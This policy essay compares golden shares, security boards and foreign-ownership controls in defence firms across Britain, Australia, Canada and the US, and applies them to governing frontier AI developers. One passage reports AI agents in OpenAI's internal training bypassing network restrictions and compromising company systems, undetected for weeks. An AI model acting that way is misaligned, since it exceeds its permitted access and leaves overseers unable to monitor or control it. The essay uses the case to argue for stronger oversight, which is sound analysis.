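Britain has a golden share in at least one foreign-owned company, the postal company Royal Mail. The government negotiated it in 2025, when the Czech investor Daniel Křetínský's group was buying the company. Freshfields' *The rise of golden shares* (2025) reports that the share lets the government veto certain strategic decisions, most notably moving the company's headquarters or tax residence abroad. The golden share is separate from the final order ministers used to protect national security, which requires Royal Mail to keep providing services that support national security.

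### Australia's share in Austal's defence subsidiary

The Australian government obtained broader rights in return for giving Austal a long-term role in naval shipbuilding. Austal created a subsidiary, Austal Defence Shipbuilding Australia, to build landing craft and other smaller naval vessels at Henderson in Western Australia. The subsidiary and the Australian Department of Defence signed the Strategic Shipbuilding Agreement on 28 August 2025, according to the department's *Strategic Shipbuilding Agreement* page.

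Austal described the terms to investors that month. The government gets a single "Sovereign Share" in the subsidiary, and a shareholders' deed sets out the rights attached to it. Austal holds all the ordinary shares, manages the subsidiary from day to day, keeps the profits and bears the losses. The government can obtain information, veto some decisions and, in limited circumstances, give the subsidiary directions. These rights are meant to protect the government's strategic objectives, which include continuous naval shipbuilding in Australia and a strong local supply chain.

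Austal's announcement does not list the decisions that the government can veto. Moriarty and colleagues believe the government could stop Austal from selling the subsidiary or using the Henderson yard in a way that harmed Australia's defence. A veto over the sale seems likely, but one over the yard is less certain because Austal owns the yard and would transfer it to the subsidiary only if the government bought the subsidiary.

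The government can do that through a call option, a right to buy all of Austal's shares in the subsidiary. The triggers include:

- termination of the shipbuilding agreement
- a third party's acquisition of control of Austal
- a third party's acquisition of all or a substantial part of Austal's business or assets
- a third party's acquisition of an interest in more than 20% of Austal, including a synthetic interest such as a swap

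The 20% trigger has exceptions. The government can consent to a larger holding, and acceptances of a takeover bid do not count while the bid is conditional. The government has also agreed to higher thresholds for Austal's existing substantial shareholders, but the announcement does not include the figures, so it is unclear how far Hanwha could increase its stake before triggering the option.

The trigger for business sales might cover more than the government intended. If Hanwha buys Austal's shipyard in Alabama, it may acquire a "substantial part" of Austal's business. The Australian government could then gain the right to buy the Henderson operation, unless the deed excludes such sales.

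If the government exercises the option, it pays fair market value. An independent accountant sets the price using agreed valuation principles, a safeguard that the Ultra undertakings lack. Austal must also transfer the Henderson yard, related equipment and production workers to the subsidiary, so that the subsidiary can operate without the rest of the group. The valuation takes this transfer into account, so the government might have to pay for a whole shipyard at short notice.

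If a change of control is likely, the government can require the subsidiary to adopt extra governance or security measures, either before exercising the option or as a cheaper alternative to it. A foreign group could therefore buy Austal and keep the subsidiary, but under new restrictions. This makes the Australian share more useful than BAE's for managing a foreign owner, although the announcement gives no examples of the measures.

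The agreement has an initial term of up to 15 years, so it could run until 2040. That covers the eight heavy landing craft in a contract Austal announced in February 2026, the last of which is due in 2038. The announcement does not specify whether the government's share would outlast the agreement.

### Canada and the United States

Canada appears to have no equivalent in its defence industry. It relies on clearance conditions and undertakings instead.

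The American government obtained a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. According to a *Harvard Law Review* article, *President Trump Acquires the United States's First-Ever Golden Share* (2026), the share lets the government appoint one independent director, a power that BAE's share no longer includes. The government can also veto plant closures, job transfers abroad, a headquarters move, purchases of competing businesses and cuts to the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest. The share has no end date. It restrains a foreign owner that already has full control, and it covers closures, which neither British defence share does. As of November 2025, Freshfields had seen no public sign of another such share in an American investment review.

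### Objections to golden shares

Critics worry that politicians will use these shares for purposes unrelated to security. In September 2025, US Steel announced it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, which employed 800 people. The Trump administration vetoed the closure and the company complied. R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the plant unprofitable and the intervention alarming. A government that holds a veto but no economic stake can save jobs at the owner's expense, so it has little financial reason to avoid using the veto.

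R Street's other examples are weaker evidence against special shares. In 2015, for instance, the French government spent about $1.3 billion on extra ordinary shares in the carmaker Renault, and the votes attached to them helped it defeat a resolution on voting rights that Renault's board supported. A British minister could not use the special share in BAE this way, because it carries no votes.

Supporters reply that a special share can confine ministers to a short list of decisions that investors know in advance. That is a good defence of BAE's 15% limit, because the directors can apply a fixed number without asking a minister. It is less convincing for a veto over plant closures, because investors can't predict whether a minister will use it, especially if a closure would eliminate hundreds of jobs shortly before an election.

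*President Trump Acquires the United States's First-Ever Golden Share* presents this flexibility as an advantage, because a company can try to persuade officials not to use a veto, whereas a fixed ban on closures would apply in all circumstances. The article also notes that the companies accepted the terms and could have abandoned the deal. But it concludes that golden shares will rarely be the right solution, because they may not be enough for the most dangerous takeovers and may scare off buyers whose takeovers pose little risk.

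A special share that limits foreign holdings can also make a company worth less to its investors, because it rules out some of the buyers who might pay most. Nippon offered $55 a share for US Steel, about 40% above the market price, while an American competitor had offered $35. Under a limit like BAE's, US Steel's shareholders could not have sold the company to Nippon. The cost to BAE's shareholders is probably smaller, because ministers could use their screening powers to block a foreign takeover even without the special share, and because anyone who buys BAE's shares now knows about the limit.

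The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled against several golden shares in the early 2000s because they restricted the free movement of capital. One was the British government's share in the airport operator BAA, which came with a 15% limit on any investor's voting shares. EU law gives governments more freedom to protect arms production, which may help explain why the shares in BAE and Rolls-Royce survived while Britain was still in the EU.

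In 2002 the same court accepted Belgium's special shares in two gas companies. Belgian ministers could object only to certain decisions about strategic assets, had to do so within a deadline and give reasons, and could be challenged in court. The ruling supports the argument for narrow vetoes. The US Steel share would probably do badly by the same standard, because its full terms are confidential and American courts cannot review a president's finding that a takeover threatens national security.

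## How strong each arrangement is when owner and government disagree

Suppose a foreign group owns all of a company that makes sonar for the host country's submarines. The group wants to move 40 of the company's software engineers to a laboratory in its own country. Most of their code is unclassified, but nobody else knows how to maintain it, and a few of the engineers also handle secret files. The group wants to replace the managing director because he or she opposes the move. It also wants a full cost breakdown of a classified upgrade that it suspects is losing money.

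The host government objects to all three demands. The group bought the company decades ago, so ministers have no takeover to review. Export controls may require a licence before some of the software leaves the country, but they apply to domestic owners too, so this comparison excludes them.

### The dispute under the British board quota

British directors on an evenly split board, like the radar maker's, can block the move only until the parent replaces them, perhaps within weeks. The new board can then approve the move and appoint a new managing director. Under UK Ministry of Defence policy, the managing director should sign the company's security instructions, so someone the parent chose would also issue the staff's rules on protecting secrets.

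Officials should hear about the plan early, because the supplier must report any change that may affect its ability to carry out classified contracts. They can reassess the board and threaten to withdraw the clearance. However, they cannot order the engineers to stay, and the policy sets no deadline for a reassessment, so the group might finish the move before the reassessment is done.

The government's position is stronger on costs. The ministry tells suppliers that information "received or generated as a consequence of the contract" may go only to people with a suitable clearance, a need to know and authority to work on it. Read literally, this rule covers a cost breakdown that the company prepares itself, though the parent would presumably still get a total for its group accounts.

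### The dispute under the Australian rating

A FOCI rating gives the government no vote on the move. The parent's chosen directors decide, and the parent can have both the managing director and the chief security officer replaced. The company must tell the Department of Defence about changes to its board and its international supply chain, so officials would probably learn of the plan. They could then lower the rating, but that would only warn the officials who manage the company's contracts.

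Suspending the membership would take longer, because the company has a right to reply first. If the company doesn't answer a request for information in an audit, the program's staff report it to contract managers only after 28 business days. The engineers could be abroad by then. A contract that requires the work to stay in Australia would help much more than the rating.

The department has better tools for withholding the costs. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2026) treats what contractors create for the government as official information and restricts it to people who need it for their official duties. Officials can also mark a document "Australian Government Access Only", which bars its release to any foreign company. A stricter marking, "Australian Eyes Only", limits it to Australian citizens, including dual citizens. A German-Australian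 director with the right clearance and a need to know could therefore read the breakdown but not pass it to the German parent.

Officials must not use these markings to hide inefficiency or restrain competition, so they could not restrict the figures just to stop the owner finding out that the upgrade loses money. They would need a security reason, such as that the figures for individual components would reveal the sonar's design.

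### The dispute under Canadian parent exclusion

The parent keeps its votes under the exclusion. With them, the parent can replace the directors, or take over their powers through a shareholder declaration, and then move the engineers and change the managing director. The new managing director would probably need screening, and the program can suspend the company's clearance if the person fails it.

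Public Services and Procurement Canada can also suspend a company that cannot prove it has a principal place of business in Canada "where the work is executed". That gives officials an argument against the move, but a weak one if the factory and most of the staff remain in Canada. Officials can more easily keep the secret files in Canada, because the company may store them only at a site that inspectors have approved for the contract.

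A suspended company has 30 days to propose a remedy. During that time, its employees normally keep their clearances and the work can continue. This protects the navy from a sudden interruption but also gives the parent company time to complete the move.

The parent may see ordinary cost reports but not classified ones. The older exclusion form also covers "protected" material, so it would bar the parent from cost figures that officials marked that way.

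### The dispute inside a SecureCo

If the engineers worked for a SecureCo on the terms Cobham accepted for Ultra, its board would have four outside directors, two inside directors and one government director. The business department's (BEIS) draft of those terms, *Anticipated Acquisition by Cobham Ultra Acquisitions Limited of Ultra Electronics Holdings plc*, requires written official approval to move listed activities abroad. If the parent's proposed move were likely to harm the sensitive contracts, it would also be a reserved matter, and the government director could veto it even if every other director supported it.

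The managing director is less secure. The SecureCo's board appoints the managing director, so the parent's two inside directors need two outside directors to vote with them to reach the four votes required for a change. The government director could veto the dismissal only if it was reasonably likely to materially harm the sensitive work or national security. The parent might argue that another competent manager would do the job just as well, but the vetting and nationality rules would stop it from simply sending someone from headquarters.

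The parent could still learn a surprising amount about costs. The ban on passing information to Advent covers material that the government supplied and intellectual property that a department at least partly owns, but it does not clearly cover the SecureCo's own accounts. The inside directors would normally see the company's finances as board members, except for classified details they lacked clearance for. The parent could therefore learn enough to object to the cost of the engineers, even though it could not move them.

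The veto takes effect at the meeting, whereas a forced sale could drag on while the two sides argued about the price.

### The dispute under a special share

A share like the one in BAE Systems would barely affect this dispute. It would give the minister no vote on the move and no special right to the company's papers. The new chief executive would have to be British, but the owner could choose any suitable Briton.

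A share like the one in Austal's defence subsidiary gives the government more power. The government can obtain information, so officials could ask about the move before it happened. They might also be able to veto it or give the subsidiary directions, but Austal has not published the list of decisions covered. Moving engineers is not a published trigger for buying the subsidiary. It could lead to one, the termination of the shipbuilding agreement, but that would probably take months.

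### Five tests

The table assumes that the owner holds all the ordinary shares, except in the BAE row, where the share restricts a listed company.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the deciding directors? | Who can remove them? | Which decisions are reserved? | What may the owner see? | Can the government force a sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British board quota | The parent, but at least half must be British residents | The parent | None | Business information, but no classified material without clearance and a need to know | No |
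| Australian rating | The parent | The parent | None in the public rules | Business information, subject to security markings | No |
| Canadian parent exclusion | The parent | The parent | How the subsidiary protects classified material | Unclassified business information | No |
| SecureCo | A department appoints the government director; the main text does not settle who appoints the outside directors | A department can replace the government director; the rules for outside directors are incomplete | Anything likely to do material harm to sensitive work or national security | Most business information, through inside directors | Yes, in three situations |
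| Special share in BAE | Shareholders | Shareholders | Changes to the protected articles | What the company gives other shareholders | Only of a foreign investor's shares above 15% |
| Special share in Austal's subsidiary | Presumably Austal | Presumably Austal | An unpublished list | Most business information, because Austal manages the subsidiary | Yes, after certain events |

The first two tests matter most for the managing director, because a parent that can replace the deciding directors can eventually replace the managing director, whatever nationality rules apply. The SecureCo's veto matters more for the engineers, because it doesn't depend on the outside directors keeping their jobs.

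### Where they stand on the American ladder

Canadian parent exclusion is closest to the board resolution, the lightest American arrangement. In both, the board formally states that the owner will not have access to secrets. But American officials use a board resolution when the owner has too few votes to elect a director, while Canada can accept a parent exclusion even when the parent elects every director.

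The British quota is slightly stronger than a board resolution because it gives British directors a chance to block a decision before the parent replaces them. It is weaker than a security control agreement, which requires at least one outside director. The United States would require a foreign group that owned the whole company to accept a special security agreement or something stricter, so the British minimum is at least two steps weaker than the American one.

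The Australian rating has no fixed place on the ladder because it measures risk without prescribing a remedy. Officials could follow it with a mild reporting duty or with conditions as strict as a proxy agreement, and outsiders would not necessarily know which. Special shares have no fixed place either. BAE's limits who can become a large shareholder, while Austal's can end the owner's control, which a proxy agreement cannot do. But Austal still runs its subsidiary from day to day, which an owner under a proxy agreement may not do.

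At board level, the SecureCo resembles a special security agreement with a government director and a forced sale added. In the sonar dispute, these additions make it stronger than its American counterpart, because one official can stop the move and a department can force the owner to sell if the risk becomes serious enough.

The SecureCo limits the parent's control of management less than the comparison suggests. The published undertakings don't clearly protect outside directors from dismissal, so the parent might replace them until it found two who would support a new managing director. A proxy agreement would prevent this because the proxy holders, not the parent, vote the shares. It is therefore stronger than the SecureCo on this point, despite the SecureCo's forced sale.

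The SecureCo rules also cover less than an American agreement, which normally covers the cleared company. They apply only to the contracts and assets that Ultra moved into the new subsidiaries, so deciding what to move is as important as writing the veto. If the 40 engineers worked elsewhere in Ultra, Cobham would still need approval to move a listed activity abroad, but no government director would sit on their company's board.

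On the other hand, the British government created SecureCos for some of its most sensitive work. An American company under a special security agreement might need a separate official finding to do comparable work. British officials evidently considered the SecureCo safe enough for this work even with the owner's directors on the board, as long as only directors with Developed Vetting saw the classified list of contracts.

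The clearance rules alone restrict the owner less than a special security agreement would on every commercial decision in the dispute. The difference is much smaller for classified material, because all three countries bar unauthorised people from it and can prosecute leaks. The American benchmark may also change, because the proposed rule on unclassified contracts, discussed in Dechert's *The Pentagon Enters Its Mitigation Era* (2026), could bring software teams like this one under American conditions even if they hold no classified material.

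### Strength in use

An owner decides whether to defy a government partly by comparing what it would gain with what it might lose. Suppose moving the engineers would save the group £6 million over five years, while its defence contracts would earn £30 million. If the group cared only about money, even a vague rule would stop the move if the group thought it had more than a 20% chance of losing the contracts. A strict ban with a £20 million penalty would not stop it if the group put the chance of enforcement at only 10%, because the expected penalty would be £2 million.

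A customer with other suppliers can therefore get more from a light rule than a regulator can from a strict one. The navy is in a worse position with the sonar company, because cancelling would hurt the navy too and the group knows it. The navy could more credibly threaten to withhold the next order or pay a second company to learn the work, but either step would take years.

The Australian audit describes lapses that went unpunished, and the Canadian evaluation records only one revocation. On this evidence, owners have little reason to fear quick punishment. But neither document shows what officials would do if an owner deliberately tried to move a vital team. Public records also leave out the cases in which a phone call from the customer changed the owner's mind.

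Monitoring matters less for the engineers than for the cost data, because officials would soon notice if 40 people left a sonar company but might never notice an emailed spreadsheet. A gradual move would be harder to catch, though. If the parent replaced each departing engineer with someone in another country, the team could move abroad over several years without a board vote.

The government has the best chance of detecting this with the SecureCo, because the government director can read the staffing plans and send them to officials. Departments can also inspect the SecureCo's records and audit its sensitive assets, but only while at least one of them has a sensitive contract with it. These rights could lapse between contracts, when an owner has the most reason to cut an idle team. The government director would still be on the board, but would have to recognise the pattern early enough to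 call a vote on it.

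## What frontier AI developers could take from these arrangements

Unlike the sonar company, a frontier AI developer may hold no secret files and sell nothing to a navy, and it may spread one research project across several countries. A government that wants to influence such a developer may have no security clearance to withdraw, so it should first check whether its investment-screening law covers the company.

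### AI in the screening laws

AI is already one of Britain's 17 sectors for mandatory notification. The 2021 regulations cover firms that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. Ministers plan to change this definition to focus on firms that create or modify AI systems and exclude most firms that only use them, according to the UK government's consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026).

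Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, which would have separated frontier developers from small firms. The government's list of revisions does not include one, so a start-up that trains a modest model might have to notify on the same terms as a frontier developer. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* reports that the changes still needed secondary legislation in September 2026. It also reports that 23% of the deals called in during 2025–26 involved acquirers with American links, so ministers examine buyers from allied countries too.

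Canada's national security test can apply to any foreign investment, so it does not need a list of sectors. Under guidelines from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, ministers can consider whether a deal would give the investor unpublished information about the design of sensitive technologies. The guidelines refer investors to the Sensitive Technology List, which includes AI. Being listed does not block a deal, but a foreign buyer can expect questions.

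Australia does not yet treat AI as a separate category when it screens foreign investment. Colla and colleagues think the power the Treasury proposed in May 2026 might extend screening to AI investments. Existing law already covers some developers, because a national security business can be a foreign company with few or no staff in Australia. If a Californian developer supplied critical AI services to Australia's defence department under a continuing contract, a foreign investor might need the Treasurer's approval to buy 10% of it, even if the sale took place entirely in the United States.

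### Google DeepMind, Cohere and the gaps between the laws

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, more than six years before the earliest deal that ministers can review under the British Act. In 2023 Google combined it with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in the United States. British ministers can therefore review a new purchase of a London start-up by Alphabet much more easily than anything Alphabet does with DeepMind.

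The table applies the laws to some possible events. The answers are inferences from the general rules, not official rulings.

| Event | Could ministers review it? |
|---|---|
| Alphabet buys a London start-up that trains its own models | Yes, and Alphabet might have to notify them first |
| Alphabet moves a DeepMind team to California | Probably not, because nobody gains control of a company or an asset |
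| An American developer opens a new laboratory in London | Probably not, unless it buys an existing business or technology |
| An American developer opens a new laboratory in Toronto | Yes, because Canada can review new businesses as well as acquisitions |
| A German investor buys a minority stake in Cohere | Yes |
| A Canadian pension fund buys a stake in Cohere | No, because the Canadian Act covers only non-Canadian investors |

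Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments. Its models are less capable than those of the leading American companies, but its ownership shows what happens when several states want influence over the same developer. In April 2026 it announced a merger with the German company Aleph Alpha. Hemmadi (2026) reported that Cohere said at the time it would remain Canadian-owned and keep its headquarters in Canada. Fortune (2026) reported that Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million and agreed to lead Cohere's next funding round.

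By September the plan had changed slightly. Cohere announced that the combined company would have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, and that the deal still needed final regulatory approvals. The next month the Canadian government said it would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*, reported that the investment came with Cohere's promise to stay Canadian and was part of a round that could reach $7 billion. The German news report *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* says Germany is taking a stake for a symbolic one euro, with special rights attached.

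The German stake looks like a special share, while the Canadian one is mainly an investment. The difference matters when the company raises money by issuing shares, because this can dilute a government's votes but not its special rights. A government with 10% of the votes falls to 8% if the company issues a quarter more shares and the government buys none.

Much also depends on whether staying Canadian refers to the company's headquarters, the nationality of its shareholders or the location of its research. If the company promised only to keep its headquarters in Canada, it could still move its best researchers to Berlin.

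### Outside directors and a short list of decisions

None of the AI proposals discussed here borrows the SecureCo terms, which British officials wrote for equipment such as sonar. Applying the defence arrangements to AI is therefore mostly an inference, though some AI researchers have reached similar ideas in other ways.

Suppose Google DeepMind's British company had a majority of outside directors, and they had to approve four kinds of decision:

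- releasing a new frontier model
- copying a model's weights to a new site
- cutting the security budget
- moving a research team abroad

Weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so the second decision is as important as the first.

The list would fail if it relied too heavily on release. Closing a workshop is a single event, but a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out. Earlier decisions include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. By the time the directors vote, the company may have spent so much on the model that refusing seems unthinkable.

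*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that developers will first use their most advanced systems internally, above all to automate AI research, and may never release some of them publicly. It recommends that each company set up a board to oversee internal use. The defence cases suggest writing that board's powers into the company's articles and giving someone other than the owner control over changes to those articles. Otherwise the owner could abolish the board when it became inconvenient.

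Defence undertakings also tend to stop an owner from ending a service, whereas an AI developer may need to withdraw a dangerous model within hours. The company should therefore need the directors' approval to expand access to a model, but managers should be free to restrict access in an emergency. A government that depends on the model would still want notice of a permanent withdrawal.

### A government director behind an information barrier

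A government director could be most useful when a developer moves research abroad. The director might spot a gradual move in the staffing plans, as with the sonar engineers, and could veto a move that came to the board as a single decision.

The information barrier in the Ultra undertakings mainly keeps company information from officials who negotiate contracts. AI developers would need a wider one, partly because a government may also own shares in a rival developer. If Canada placed a director on the board of an American company's Toronto subsidiary, that director should not brief the officials who manage the government's stake in Cohere. The barrier should arguably exclude some intelligence officials too, because they might want to exploit an unreleased model's hacking ability instead of reporting it as a danger.

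A director can act only on what the company notices and reports. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A government director who read every board paper in June would probably have learned nothing about the incident. To detect it, the director would need technical staff with access to the company's logs, and that work is closer to an evaluator's job than a director's.

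### A security committee closed to the owner

A security committee of outside directors could decide who may see or copy the weights. Stix and colleagues recommend something similar for internal systems, with tiers of access based on need and potentially on security clearance. They drew on rules for other dangerous research, such as work with biological agents. The defence arrangements add a rule that keeps the owner off the committee.

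At Google DeepMind, the committee might be unable to stop the parent company's engineers from copying the model weights. A sonar company can lock its drawings in a vault, but a large model runs on many chips in data centres that those engineers maintain. To prevent copying, the subsidiary would need its own data centre and staff, or technical controls that the parent could not switch off. Either would be expensive and would make it harder for researchers in London and California to work on the same model.

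### Excluding the parent from classified work

Parent exclusion would be easier to apply, as long as it covered only what the subsidiary added to the model. Suppose an American developer sends its basic model to its Canadian subsidiary, which trains it further on secret intelligence reports so that it can analyse them. The parent could formally give up access to the reports, the adapted weights and the questions officials ask the model without losing anything it needs for its own products.

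The exclusion would cause trouble if the subsidiary's classified tests uncovered a serious flaw, such as a way to make the model give instructions for a biological weapon. The parent trained the model and sells it to millions of other people, but under a strict exclusion it would not learn of the flaw and so could not fix it for them. The agreement should therefore let cleared officials pass on enough detail to fix a flaw without revealing the secret material that exposed it.

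The exclusion would also give Canada no say over the next model. The parent could still release it, raise its price or withhold it from Canada.

### Forced sale and rented computing power

A forced sale works best if the business can survive alone, and few AI subsidiaries could. A laboratory that rents its computing power from its parent would lose its main supplier when it was sold, unless the parent were required to keep supplying it.

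Even an independent developer may not control the computers it uses. Canada is contributing up to $240 million to a $725 million computing project for Cohere, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*. CoreWeave, an American company, is to build and operate the data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, with Cohere as its main tenant, so anyone who bought Cohere would acquire the tenancy but not the data centre.

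A government could require the parent to keep renting computers to the new owner at a fixed price for several years. That would protect existing services but do less for research, because a contract for today's capacity would not be enough to train the next model if it needed three times as much.

Weights also differ from a workshop because the seller can keep a copy. If the government wanted to take the technology away from a hostile owner, it would have to prove that every copy was gone, which might be impossible. If it only wanted the service to continue, it would not need a sale. The developer could leave a copy with a cleared custodian, who would release it if the owner withdrew the service. This arrangement resembles the right of access to source code in the Ultra undertakings. Its drawback is that spies would have one more copy to steal.

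### Leverage without classified contracts

Many AI services need no classified material, so the threat of losing a facility clearance would have little effect on the companies that sell them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a broader purchasing rule for the United States, under which federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had been through a recognised safety evaluation. This resembles a clearance, but depends on the product's safety instead of the company's access to secrets.

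The strength of such a rule depends on how much the government buys. Suppose a developer earns £200 million a year from the British government, and delaying a new model would cost it £50 million a week in other sales. A delay of more than four weeks would cost it more than a year of government contracts. Faced with such a delay, a developer that cared only about money would release the model and give up the contracts.

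A government can reduce its dependence on contracts by legislating for access to its whole market. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 British ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry are to follow.

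This approach would cover Google DeepMind regardless of when Google bought it. It could also cover a developer with no British subsidiary, though ministers might struggle to punish a company that had no staff or assets in the country. Inspection would not give Britain a say in where Alphabet puts its researchers.

### Two governments and one board

Nationality rules for directors become harder to apply when several governments want them. Suppose a developer has laboratories in London and Toronto, and its parent company has eight directors. If Britain and Canada each required a majority of their own nationals, the board would need five Britons and five Canadians, or ten directors in all. If each required only half, four Britons and four Canadians would fill the board, leaving no seat for an American investor or a German founder. Each government might also want one of its own nationals as chair,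 with a casting vote.

Dual nationals would not solve this. Britain counts them towards the British half of a cleared supplier's board, but only if they live in the UK. If Canada also required its half to live in Canada, a British-Canadian could not ordinarily meet both rules.

Cohere may soon face a version of the problem. Europe's cloud legislation defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*. On a strict reading, Cohere could qualify only under European control, which would presumably break its promise to stay Canadian. Nobody has tested the rule yet, as Stan notes, and European officials might accept a Berlin headquarters or a protected German subsidiary. Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", perhaps to satisfy both sides.

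Governments could share a board more easily if each had a veto over a few decisions instead of a majority. But each additional veto makes it more likely that a release will be blocked. If four governments each had an independent 10% chance of blocking a release, at least one would block it about 34% of the time. That rate might be acceptable for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it would be too high for ordinary updates. A government could also use its veto to bargain for something unrelated, such as a new data centre.

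Limiting each country's veto to decisions about its own laboratories and contracts would help. Release would remain a shared problem, because a model whose weights are public in one country is soon available in all of them.

### What national subsidiaries leave to the parent

If a developer had a separate subsidiary in each country, each subsidiary's board could have a majority of that country's nationals. A British subsidiary could have British outside directors and a British government director, and a Canadian one could have Canadian equivalents. Each subsidiary could protect its government's data, employ security-cleared staff and decide who worked on classified projects. The two governments would not have to agree on the parent company's board.

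The parent would still make most of the decisions that determine how dangerous or useful the models are, including what to train, how much to spend on safety and when to release a model. A British board could refuse to offer a new model to British customers, but the parent could still release it elsewhere.

Subsidiaries offer more protection against losing a service. Suppose a British subsidiary keeps a copy of the model's weights in its own data centre, and the parent's government orders the parent to stop serving foreign customers. The subsidiary could keep running the model for hospitals and government departments, unless foreign export rules also bound it. It would get no improvements or security fixes from the parent, and within a year or two its users might prefer a competitor's model.

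The arrangement also requires a copy of the model's weights in each country. With five national subsidiaries, someone could steal the weights from at least five places, so a government should ask for its own copy only if losing the service would do more harm than the extra risk of theft.

### Evaluators, equity and Anthropic's trust

Current American proposals differ over who should be able to stop a developer. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

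Some companies have promised a weaker version. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and that OpenAI made the same commitment. They note that independent evaluators can currently look and warn but cannot stop anything.

OpenAI's blueprint would require a government evaluation before the most capable models reach the public. The developer would still decide whether to release a model, and could go ahead without penalty if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan (2026) criticises this proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, writing that its force would depend on the agency having enough staff and tools. She contrasts it with a framework from Anthropic, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed government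 tests.

Outside directors have a vote but may see only what managers put in the board papers. A government could require evaluators, who can read the logs but have no vote, to report directly to those directors, and could give the directors a veto over release. None of these proposals combines evaluators and outside directors in this way, but the combination would deal with the reporting failure in the OpenAI incident better than either would alone.

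Government equity instead gives the state votes as an owner. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed transferring half the stock of leading AI companies to a public fund, with government representatives on each board. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the idea, also reports in *AI* that President Trump has discussed partnerships in which the government would share AI companies' profits. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and could reportedly donate shares to start it. Congress would have to create the fund and decide which agency held the shares.

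With exactly half of the votes, the government could block any resolution that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. But half of the stock might not carry half of the votes. According to Fortune's October 2026 description of Anthropic's filing to go public, a single share held for the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except board elections. On those matters, the government would have half of the remaining votes, or about 25% of the total, unless Congress also changed the company's voting structure.

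The same filing describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The trustees may not directly hold stock in the company. The trust offers a way to appoint outside directors, which the published SecureCo terms do not settle. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't simply vote out the trust's directors over a decision they dislike.

The trust is still a private body, and the rules that give it power can change. It has no duty to protect Britain's supply of AI or Canada's secrets. A national subsidiary could adapt the idea by giving a trust of security-cleared citizens a special class of share with the sole right to elect and remove the subsidiary's outside directors. The government would have to approve any change to that right, because otherwise the parent could take it back.

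The table compares the proposals and the trust.

| Proposal or structure | What it adds | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory government evaluation | The developer |
| Anthropic's framework | Compulsory testing | The government |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The government |
| Sanders's plan | Government shares and directors | The board, with government members |
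| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Directors chosen by people without a direct shareholding | The board |

These American proposals would not give an ally a vote. American public ownership could even make allied governments more suspicious, because British assessors count a foreign government's stake as a factor in FOCI. Canada gives extra scrutiny to investments of any value by state-owned investors. If the United States took half of OpenAI, OpenAI might therefore find it harder to buy a Canadian start-up. Cohere could face similar scrutiny over its Canadian and German public shareholders if it tried to buy a British start-up.

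### Whether a government director would check power or add to it

Supporters of public control worry that a few executives could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. Stix and colleagues describe how a company that automated its own research might secretly pull far ahead of its rivals and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. They recommend sharing information about internal systems with government agencies. Although they do not propose a government director, a director with the right to see board papers might notice such a plan before a regulator who waited for a public release. Sanders goes further, arguing that government votes could "block decisions that hurt our citizens".

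American Action Forum replies that government directors would use the companies for political ends. Companies might also use their government directors to lobby for rules that kept out competitors, and customers might choose an AI product for its connections to the White House. If one government had directors at every leading developer, those directors could steer the whole industry even if a different person sat on each board. American competition law already bars one person from serving on the boards of two competitors because of a similar risk.

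These objections are strongest against large shareholdings. A government that owns half of a company profits when the company does well, so it has a reason to award the company contracts and be lenient about its safety failures. A director creates less of this conflict if the government owns no shares. The worry about the government steering the industry remains, because a minister could give the same instructions to directors at several companies.

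The American Action Forum paper, which is mainly about competition, does not discuss a more serious danger. A government could use its position inside a developer to get early access to a powerful model and turn it against political opponents or other countries. The director would then add to the most dangerous concentration of power instead of checking it. The US Steel veto shows that a government can protect jobs by using a right obtained in a security review, and the temptations would be much greater with a frontier model.

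The terms of the appointment could reduce this danger. A director who can only block listed decisions has less power than one who can order the company to build something or hand over a model. Under the Ultra undertakings, a department can replace its director at any time, so a minister could dismiss one who refused an improper request. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would protect the director better but make it harder to replace someone who had grown too close to the company.
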